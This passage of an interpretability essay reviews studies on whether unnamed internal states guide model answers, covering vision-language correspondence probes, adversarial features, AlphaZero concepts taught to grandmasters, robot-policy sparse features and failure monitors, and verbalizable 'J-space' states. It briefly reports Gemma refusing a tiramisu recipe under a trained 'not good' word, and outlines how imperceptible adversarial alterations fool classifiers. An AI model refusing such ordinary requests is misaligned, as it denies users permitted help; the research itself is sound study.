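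Neither study settles the matter for real objects. Zhang writes of photographs that the finding holds "whether or not the entities can be named", but never sorts the marked points by whether they have names. The claim may be true, but Zhang's evidence about names comes entirely from drawn shapes. Shahgir and colleagues did sort the points, and most of their models had a larger gap for the unnamed ones, though their readout had the advantage Zhang objects to. Someone could apply their sorting to Zhang's results for each question to see whether the unnamed points differ, without rerunning the models.

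### Two places where a match gets lost

Zhang got a different result with photographs of different objects than with shapes. On SPair-71k, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 43.8 per cent of questions correctly, or 46.0 per cent after calibration. The probe at the answer position scored 43.3 per cent, so it found no better answer there than the model gave. A readout at the marked spots, on pictures without the marks, was 16.3 points more accurate than that probe. The gap was 25.9 points for InternVL3.5-8B and 14.3 for Gemma-3-12B. The vectors for the image patches contained the information, but most of it never reached the position from which the model answers.

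So the models fail in two ways. With exact copies, the larger models compare the shapes and the result reaches the answer position, but it has little effect on the output. With two different bicycles, the models barely make the comparison. Changing how a model turns its last activation into a letter can't fix the second failure, because the match is mostly absent from that activation.

Zhang also tested how well the model matched points between two views of the same scene, using the HPatches dataset. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 77.0 per cent of the time, and the probe was only 2.6 percentage points better than the calibrated answers. Zhang generated the points geometrically and did not pick them for having names, so many are presumably nameless. A model can evidently match such points well when both pictures show the same scene.

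### The attention heads that compare the pictures

Each layer has several attention heads, and each head selects in its own way which other positions to use information from. A position can use information only from earlier ones, so comparing a spot in the first picture with one in the second requires either positions in the second picture to use information from the first, or later positions to use information from both.

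Zhang looked for heads in which each lettered shape attends strongly to its own copy in the first picture, and blocked the strongest of these to find which were needed. This left 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B. Zhang then kept these heads' total attention to the first picture the same but spread it evenly over the whole picture. This avoids pushing the activations outside their normal range, which blocking attention altogether did on about half of the squiggle questions in Qwen3-VL-8B.

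| Model | Test | Normal accuracy | With attention spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Squiggles | 41.2 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Same scene | 76.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Different objects | 46.6 | 44.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Squiggles | 48.6 | 28.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Same scene | 53.6 | 36.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Different objects | 34.8 | 35.6 |

Interfering with other heads, including ones that pay similar amounts of attention to the first picture, never lowered accuracy by more than 6.8 points. With the squiggles, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing when Zhang removed the information about where to look, so the correct answers above that level had depended on comparing shapes that have no name. This doesn't rule out private descriptions inside the model, but it is hard to explain if only things with existing words can affect an answer.

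The heads are less selective on harder material. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to REF from the right option was about 10.4 times as strong as from the wrong options for squiggles, 1.9 times for views of the same scene, and 1.3 times for different objects. Wrong options attend to REF partly because it is the only marked spot. When Zhang drew identical, unlabelled marks at the places in the first picture that matched the wrong options, much of those options' attention shifted to their own places. The heads seem to locate marked places first and then compare what is there.

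### Training the comparison

Zhang next trained only these heads on 2,000 SPair-71k questions, with the correct letter as the only feedback. The training changed what the heads look for and what they respond to, and the number of parameters it adjusted was equal to about 0.02 per cent of the model's total. The table gives accuracy on new pairs of photographs, averaged over different orders of the letters.

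| What training could change | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .430 | .354 |
| The comparison heads | .712 | .605 |
| Random heads in the same layers | .677 | .584 |
| Other heads with similar attention to the first picture | .679 | .580 |
| Attention in all layers, with slightly more adjustable numbers | .792 | .728 |

The rise from .430 to .712 shows that a small change can repair much of the failure without teaching the model any names. The evidence that these particular heads cause the failure is weaker, because training random heads achieved most of the same improvement. Training the comparison heads beat training random heads by 3.6 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 2.1 in InternVL3.5-8B, against a target of 3 points that Zhang had set in advance. The training also lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on squiggles from .526 to .366.

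A transplant experiment gives stronger evidence for the role of the comparison heads. Zhang copied only these heads' attention patterns from the models trained in all layers into the untrained models. This recovered between 35 and 51 per cent of the improvement in three trained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, and between 21 and 30 per cent in InternVL3.5-8B. Patterns from random heads recovered almost nothing. Training all layers had therefore changed how the comparison heads compare the pictures. It had also improved the models in ways that did not depend on these patterns, since putting the old patterns back into the trained Qwen models removed only 13 to 17 per cent of the improvement.

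### When information is present but the answer doesn't depend on it

A model uses decodable information if changing that information changes the output in the way its content predicts. Zhang tested this by editing the signal the probe had found at the answer position. In Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, removing that signal, doubling it or multiplying it by four changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points on both squiggles and views of the same scene. Random edits of similar size had about the same effect.

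Such a result could mean that nothing added at that layer has much effect, so Zhang pushed the activation towards a letter the model had not chosen. The strongest push changed the answer to that letter on 2.8 to 3.8 per cent of squiggle questions and 9.6 to 18.6 per cent of same-scene questions, more than random pushes did. Pushing along the probe's direction changed no more than 1.6 per cent of answers, which is within the range for random pushes. Changes at this layer do affect answers, but so weakly for squiggles that the test could have missed a modest use of the signal.

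The comparison matters to the answer, because accuracy drops sharply when the heads can't make it. But the model doesn't seem to use the particular trace of the comparison that the probe reads. On same-scene questions, the model is usually right and the probe usually agrees with it, yet editing the probe's signal has no effect there either. A probe can therefore find the right answer in an activation while the model reaches the same answer in another way.

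### Nameable information that fails to guide the answer

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, found the same problem with directions that have ordinary names. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether, from the camera's viewpoint, one object was left or right of another, above or below it, or in front of or behind it. They trained a probe for each pair of opposites and compared it with the model's answers. Then they replaced each picture with a grey rectangle of the same size to test whether the answers depended on the picture. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

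| Direction | Probe | Answers with the picture | Answers with a grey rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| In front or behind | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

The model uses the picture to tell left from right. It does no better on above and below with the picture than without it, although the probe was most accurate on that distinction. Strengthening the vertical signal raised accuracy from about 59 to 79 per cent, but it helped almost as much with the grey rectangle, by 19 points compared with 21. The gain therefore does not prove that the model had the knowledge and needed help to use it. Liao and colleagues conclude that the intervention had amplified a tendency to answer "above".

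They also attribute the probe's success to that habit, which is harder to accept. A fixed preference for "above" would be the same on every question, so a probe couldn't use it to separate the two cases 94 per cent of the time. The probe must have picked up something that varied, perhaps from the pictures or from which objects the question mentioned. The model's answers still did not depend on seeing the scene.

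On depth questions, seeing the picture makes the model less accurate. Rewording the questions to use "closer" and "farther" didn't help. The same model judges depth correctly on some other tests, and Liao and colleagues suggest that it learned conflicting conventions for describing space. If so, "in front" is a good label for what their probe detects but doesn't describe well how the model uses it. They found broadly the same three patterns in thirteen other models, with exceptions mainly among the smaller ones.

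The same mismatch between what a model encodes and what it answers occurs with colours, materials and shapes. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked two VLMs questions such as what colour a traffic light is. Their probe applied the logit lens to the patches that show the object and checked whether the right word, such as "red", ranked above other colours. The method finds only nameable content because it searches for words. It found evidence for both the object and the right answer in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

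Because a probe can be wrong, they also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object and reran the probe:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors where the probe finds no evidence) ÷ (the same share with noise).

For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6 per cent of errors. The published bound of 77.5 per cent implies that this share rose to about 69 per cent with noise, since 1 − 15.6 ÷ 69 is about 0.775. The bound for Qwen was 61.0 per cent. Both bounds rest on the assumption that the probe finds no evidence at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as when the object is noisy. That assumption could fail if a model encodes "red" for a blurred stop sign because stop signs are usually red. The probe is also given the object's location, so Zhang's objection to the earlier readout applies here too.

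Veikherman and colleagues then increased the models' attention to the object. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12 per cent of the others. The difference suggests that the models can use some of the encoded information, but about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained.

Yes-or-no questions give weaker evidence of the same kind. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Genpei Zhang (2026; not the Zhang of *Seen but Unsaid*) asked three models whether a given object was in a picture. In 68 to 91 per cent of the errors, the logit lens showed the right answer at some middle layer before the model gave the wrong one. These right answers may reflect only a bias towards "yes" in the middle layers, because in these errors the lens showed "yes" almost regardless of what the picture contained. It showed "yes" in at least 95 per cent of cases where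 a model wrongly answered "no", but showed "no" in fewer than 5 per cent of cases where a model wrongly answered "yes".

Genpei Zhang also replaced activations in the failed cases with activations from questions that the model had answered correctly. This corrected none of 50 answers in one model, none of 44 in another, and at most one of 50 in the third. But the design made success unlikely. Suppose the model is asked whether a picture contains a dog, and it wrongly answers "no". The replacement had to come from a question with the opposite right answer, so it came from one that the model had correctly answered "no". Inserting it could only push the model toward the answer it was already giving, even if the model relied heavily on that activation.

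One attention head in InternVL3-8B was an exception. It had the clearest effect on the answer of any component, but neither "yes" nor "no" was ever among the five words the logit lens gave for it. Replacing this head's output corrected 13 of 50 answers, while replacing a different head's output in the same layer corrected none of the 50 in a follow-up test. Part of the effect may be plain disruption, because replacing the output with random numbers of the same size corrected 7 of 50.

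### Testing whether an unnamed state is the basis of an answer

These failures suggest what a good test needs. The model must have the information, the answer must depend on the picture, and changing the information must produce the particular change in the answer that its content predicts. An experimenter can check all of this without a word for the content. Suppose a model usually matches the unnamed joint at the front of a bicycle frame, and the second photograph has B on that joint and D on an equally nameless joint near the saddle. The test could go as follows:

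1. Collect runs with REF on each joint, using many different bicycles, and find a pattern of activation that distinguishes them.
2. Run the model with REF on the front joint, so that it answers "B".
3. Repeat the run, but replace that pattern with one from a run where REF was on the rear joint and the right letter was A.
4. See which letter the model now chooses.

If the pattern represents the place and the model uses it, the answer should change to "D". An answer of "A" would suggest the replacement carried over the letter from the other run. If the answer stays "B", the model doesn't depend on this pattern, or has another source for the same information. Replacing the pattern with one from a different picture of the front joint shouldn't change the answer, and neither should random changes of the same size.

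The model might still be using a rough description, such as "part of the frame". To rule this out, the experimenter can choose two places that the model describes in the same words. If replacing the pattern moves the answer from one place to the other, the description can't explain the change, because it fits both places equally well.

Passing this test would show that the unnamed state is a cause of the answer and that the answer depends on the state's content. Before calling the joint the model's *reason*, many philosophers would also want the information to be available for other purposes. The experimenter could test this by asking whether the paint at REF is scratched, or which of the tubes meeting there is thicker, and checking whether replacing the same pattern also switches those answers to the other joint.

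Zhang's experiments already test part of this. Spreading out the heads' attention made answers about squiggles worse, which shows that those answers depend on comparing the squiggles, but it doesn't predict which wrong letter the model will choose. The transplants are more informative, since inserting better attention patterns moved answers towards the right letters and raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on photographs from .436 to between .549 and .619. Zhang reports that gain for named and unnamed points together, so it could in principle come mostly from pedals and other parts that have names.

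## Features that guide behaviour without an existing word

Some image classifiers rely on patterns that people can't see, unlike the squiggles and the bicycle joint, which are visible but have no names. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that such patterns can be enough to recognise what is in a photograph. Ilyas and colleagues were trying to explain adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. They proposed that the alterations work because they change patterns that help to predict the right label. Other researchers had mostly treated these errors as oddities of high-dimensional data or of a limited training set.

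### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues count any function that turns an image into a number as a feature, so "how furry the picture is" would be one. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) over the images x is above zero, so that it tends to be higher for one class than for the other. It is also robust if that average stays above zero after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to every image. The features that interested them are useful but not robust. They tested whether a classifier could learn from these features alone:

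1. Take a photograph of, say, a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Alter the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier labels the picture "cat". To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Give the picture the label "cat", and treat the rest of the training set in the same way.
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures only, and test it on unaltered photographs with the right labels.

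To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. The table shows the percentage of ordinary photographs that the new classifiers labelled correctly. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score 10 per cent. Restricted ImageNet has larger photographs in a few broad classes.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with the right labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
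| Altered towards a random class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered by a fixed rule, such as dog to cat | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The bottom row is the best evidence. When every altered dog has the label "cat", a classifier that relied on visible shape would call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. These classifiers did far better than guessing, so the invisible patterns must often have outweighed the visible ones. With random classes, visible shape is almost uninformative, although Gabriel Goh found that visible features could explain a small part of the accuracy there.

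Ordinary classifiers use these patterns too, since changing the pattern made the first classifier switch from "dog" to "cat". The patterns therefore causally ground its answers.

### Artefacts or real properties

In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether features like these are real properties that science could study or artefacts of the way deep networks process images. Even an artefact can be informative. A lens flare, for example, comes from light bouncing inside a camera and matches no streak in the scene, but someone who understands cameras can use it to work out where the sun was. A model that relies on artefacts could therefore be highly accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't answer Buckner's question.

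The relabelling experiment rules out the possibility that the alterations only exploited a quirk of the first classifier, because a new classifier learned something from them about unaltered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on pictures altered for a single network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures, which suggests that all the designs rely on similar patterns.

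Other adversarial examples seem to exploit quirks. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer to other networks and can't be used to train a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot in a particular set of weights without changing any predictive feature.

It is harder to tell whether the useful patterns belong to dogs or only to one collection of dog photographs. The test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, so a pattern caused by how people chose or compressed the pictures could predict the label in both. Testing the classifiers on photographs from different sources would help distinguish the two. On a functional theory, the network's state could have content in either case because the pattern has led to correct labels, but that content might be closer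 to "the sort of picture this collection labels as a dog" than to "dog".

These features have no existing name, and they probably also fail the new-word version of the requirement, at least for people without instruments, because the alterations are too small to notice. They still produce many right answers, which is strong evidence that causal grounding does not require nameability in either sense.

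### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The new-word version requires that a person can learn to recognise the thing and give it a word. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested the first half of this requirement with some of the world's best chess players. AlphaZero, a program, became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing human games. The researchers looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and grandmasters lacked. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant, and represent it as a direction v in the network's activations.

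AlphaZero chooses a move with the help of a search through possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with others it had considered and rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activation after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ its activation after t moves of a rejected one. They then looked for the v with

the smallest |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

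This procedure finds v without using human labels. The inequality requires the preferred continuation to score at least as high on v as the other continuation at every step. In practice, another condition must rule out the trivial solution where v is zero. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Making the sum small sets most of the entries of v to zero, which removes information that isn't needed to tell the continuations apart.

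Schut and colleagues searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the results twice:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, and compared this with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
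- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each v from the activations that AlphaZero's own games produce in the network, and then from the activations that human games produce. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that were left.

At those rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the teaching experiment. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

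| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, where Black can attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This takes an extra move, but the pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king, and White can later give up the queen for a lasting advantage. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose. Schut and colleagues describe the underlying concept as the use of tactical threats for long-term and defensive aims, but they warn that their description may not capture all of it. They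 add that any description in existing words will make a new concept sound like old ones, and that a truly new one may need its own term. A grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

The results suggest that people can learn at least some of AlphaZero's concepts from examples, without a word for them. But the study is very small, and Schut and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept. They also recognise that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general. The researchers used random positions as a comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, but not when they taught the grandmasters. Giving a second group AlphaZero's moves in random positions to study, followed by the same test, could show how much the specific concepts mattered.

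The grandmasters also saw only concepts that had passed a test of whether a network could learn them from a few positions. We therefore can't infer from their scores how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, and some of the concepts the filters discarded may be impossible for anyone to learn.

It is also uncertain whether AlphaZero chooses its moves *because of* these vectors. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that amplifying a concept's vector moved AlphaZero's play towards that concept, but this was part of a check on concepts that people had already labelled. For the new concepts, the evidence is that the vectors separate preferred continuations from rejected ones and that positions chosen with them are good teaching material. Amplifying or removing the new vectors would test whether they influence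 AlphaZero's moves.

### Named and unnamed features in robots

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, studied three such policies, all vision-language-action models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the policies' activations and used a fixed rule to name the features from a list they had written before looking at any feature. Some names describe the present state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe a decision, such as "gripper closing next".

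A feature gets a description as its name if the feature has been active at least 50 times, the description is true at least 90 per cent of those times, and the feature is active in at least 5 per cent of the cases where the description is true. If several descriptions qualify, the feature gets the one for which it is active in the most cases. The name counts as reliable only if it meets the same standards on new attempts at a task.

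By this test, very few features kept a name. Of the 16,384 features in each dictionary for the policy OpenVLA, 15 to 31 kept the name of a decision and 13 to 28 the name of a state, depending on the set of tasks, which is together less than 0.4 per cent. On a physical robot that put a pot and a lid on a stove, 28 of 8,192 features in one part of the policy π0.5 kept names for things read at a single position in the input, and another 122 kept names for things that are true at every position.

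Ahmed and colleagues also checked how well the named features tracked events during new attempts. The median precision per concept was 0.74 and 0.75 for the policy LingBot-VLA on its two tasks, 0.88 to 1.00 for OpenVLA, and 0.62 to 0.85 for π0.5 in simulation. At a precision of 0.75, a feature's name is wrong about a quarter of the time the feature is active.

The names of OpenVLA's features also predict what the features do. Ahmed and colleagues held one feature at a time at a high value while the simulated robot moved. For twelve of fourteen kinds of motion, the share of steps in the named direction rose from 25 per cent or less to 92 per cent or more. Holding other features at the same relative strength had little effect.

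In π0.5, the same test gave the opposite result. Holding the feature named for movement in one direction, +x, at a high value *reduced* the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent. Another feature had no name under the rule but raised the share to 100 per cent. The closest description on the list, movement in the direction −x, was true at most 37 per cent of the time when features of this kind were active.

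This is evidence that the unnamed feature can control the robot's behaviour, but not that it helps the robot perform well. Holding the feature high also reduced the robot's success at the task from 100 per cent to zero, and such a strong intervention may not resemble anything that happens in normal operation. Ahmed and colleagues concentrated on the named features, so it is unknown what most of the unnamed ones do. Many may track something missing from the list of concepts, such as the texture of the table, or track a listed concept too loosely to be matched with it.

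The unnamed part of π0.5's activation seems to add little to failure detection. A monitor that used only the named features had a 0.991 chance of scoring a failed attempt as more alarming than a successful one, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that used the whole activation. But noticing a failure may require much less information than picking up a bowl. Testing whether the policy needs the unnamed features would require switching all of them off during ordinary attempts and seeing whether the robot still succeeds.

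Even the named features represent more than their names describe. The monitor for π0.5 used 4,425 named features but only 31 concepts, an average of more than 140 features per concept. Some of these may be near duplicates in different layers, but others probably distinguish between situations that share a name, such as different ways of approaching a bowl.

### New words for machine concepts

If a model's concepts don't fit existing words, people could invent new ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that interpretability needs new words both for machine concepts that people should learn and for human concepts that machines should learn. A new word can replace a paragraph of description and combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". It can also keep people from confusing a machine concept with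 a human one. OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call what it tracks sentiment_M, as a reminder that the machine's category probably differs from the human one.

They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and they expect the difference to grow as machines surpass people. The evidence on this is mixed. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that simple readouts could recover many human chess concepts from the network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded playing like a person. A system can therefore learn to represent many things people have words for just because those things matter to the task.

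However, a successful readout doesn't prove that the system has the human concept. In π0.5, readouts trained on labels from the simulator found the movement decisions almost perfectly, but their directions pointed against the ones that produced the movements. The classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues studied were trained on many photographs with visible ears and tails, but still learned to rely on patterns nobody can see. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that models will become both robust and interpretable only if their training includes human preferences about features. These results make it unsafe to assume either that a model has learned a human concept or that it hasn't.

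To show how a new word could work, Hewitt and colleagues added one to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model. They trained only the vector that represents this word at the model's input and left the rest of the model unchanged. The training data consisted of requests containing the word, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Two of their experiments teach Gemma a human concept:

- **Length.** They replaced the word "ensure" with a new word in requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. With the ordinary word, Gemma never met these limits on the test requests. With the new word, it met them much more often.
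- **Diversity.** They asked Gemma to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its average chance of having found the number was only about 20 per cent. Random guessing would reach 69 per cent after ten guesses. A new word trained to mean roughly "different from before" made the guesses much more varied and greatly improved the chance of success.

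The third experiment goes in the other direction. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each request, and the researchers trained a word, good_M, on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma later gave its own answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 when the researchers had asked for "extremely good_M" answers, and 3.2 when they had asked for "extremely not good_M" ones. In one of the "not good_M" cases, it refused to provide a recipe for tiramisu. This helped show the researchers what Gemma rated poorly, since it often gave refusals its lowest scores. But the experiment doesn't test whether people can learn what good_M means and predict Gemma's scores on new answers, as the grandmasters had to predict AlphaZero's moves.

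Gemma already scored some answers higher than others before anyone introduced good_M. The word made this preference easier to refer to and to use in a request. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words might be possible for any concept. Their case is about communication, much like the argument that people need intelligible explanations of decisions that affect them. It doesn't support the idea that a state must have a word before it can guide what a model does.

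A name can still change how a model processes something. The vision-language models that learned arbitrary names for squiggles became better at matching them. States linked to words might therefore be able to do things in a language model that other states can't.

### States that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigated this possibility at the AI company Anthropic. Their idea comes from global workspace theory, according to which the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, where many other processes can use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the brain's control of posture, which people can't observe in themselves, with a deliberate plan to go shopping,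 which they can describe and revise. Gurnee and colleagues ask whether some of a model's states play a part in its processing similar to that of information in the brain's workspace, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

They look for such states with a method called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to an activation at one layer would affect what the model says, both immediately and later in the text. Let h(ℓ, t) be the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) the activation at the last layer at the same or a later position t′. The lens for layer ℓ is the matrix

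J = the average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(ℓ, t),

over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts. To read an activation h, they calculate

scores = W × norm(J h),

where "norm" rescales the vector and W is the same matrix as in the logit lens. The words with the highest scores are those that h tends to make the model say, on average over many contexts. The logit lens uses W without J, so it assumes that every layer represents things in the same way as the last one. Averaging over many texts matters because it picks out states that the model *could* talk about, as opposed to states that happen to affect one particular sentence.

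The method gives one direction in activation space for each vocabulary item. J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the set of states that a few of these directions can form together. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, describes J-space as a reportable part of the model's activity within a band of middle layers.

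The J-space often contains words that appear in neither the input nor the output. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, along with words such as "thoughts". With other inputs, the lens showed that the model had recognised a bug in code or the function of a protein.

When researchers suppressed the J-space, a model could still speak fluently, analyse its input and draw many simple inferences, but it had trouble with more complex internal reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without any interruption, although the training had never directly involved that behaviour. Removing words like "honest" from the J-space largely reversed the improvement.

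These results support the claim that states a model can put into words play a special role in its flexible reasoning. Suppressing the J-space did more damage than one might have expected, given that it is a small part of the activity and most of the features Gurnee and colleagues examined lie outside it. They also found that J-space directions interact with the model's weights more broadly than other directions do, as one would expect if many processes share the information.

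This does not show that a language model's reasons must be nameable. The case of D.F. suggested that a consideration is an agent's own reason only if the agent can use it for more than one purpose. If only verbalizable states can be used this way, then only verbalizable states can be a language model's reasons. The argument is valid, but the evidence does not establish that only verbalizable states can be used this way. Gurnee and colleagues began with states defined by their effect on words and found that these were also useful for other things. Testing whether nameless states can be just as useful would require collecting states that many different tasks depend on, then checking how many of them have a word. Even if verbalizable states are more widely used on average, some nameless states could still be very widely used.

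The lens could also miss states that the model can talk about. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary item, so it would have no direction for "the joint between the head tube and the top tube". Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete, and they propose extensions to longer phrases. A state's absence from the J-space therefore doesn't show that the model can't put it into words, let alone that it has no content.

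An internal state might be useful for many purposes because it is linked to a word, or it might be linked to a word because many processes, including speech, already use it. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could find something a model responds to in only one task, teach the model a name for it without training on any other task, and test whether the model can then use the information in other tasks. The squiggle names offer some early support for the view that words help, but models also learned to match new shapes without any names.

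The stronger claim, that only states a system can put into words count as its reasons, implies that AlphaZero never had a reason for any move, because it has no vocabulary. If we accept this because AlphaZero isn't an agent, then it also had no reasons for the moves that people can explain, such as those that protect the king, and the lack of a word for its new concepts makes no difference. The claim would also deny reasons to the rats that stopped pressing a lever when it no longer brought food.

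The evidence better supports the weaker claim that, in models that learn mainly from text, a state the model can't verbalize is less likely to be available for many purposes. In these models, being able to say something and being able to reason flexibly with it usually go together. But researchers can test any particular state directly by changing it and seeing how many different tasks are affected, whether or not anyone has a word for it.
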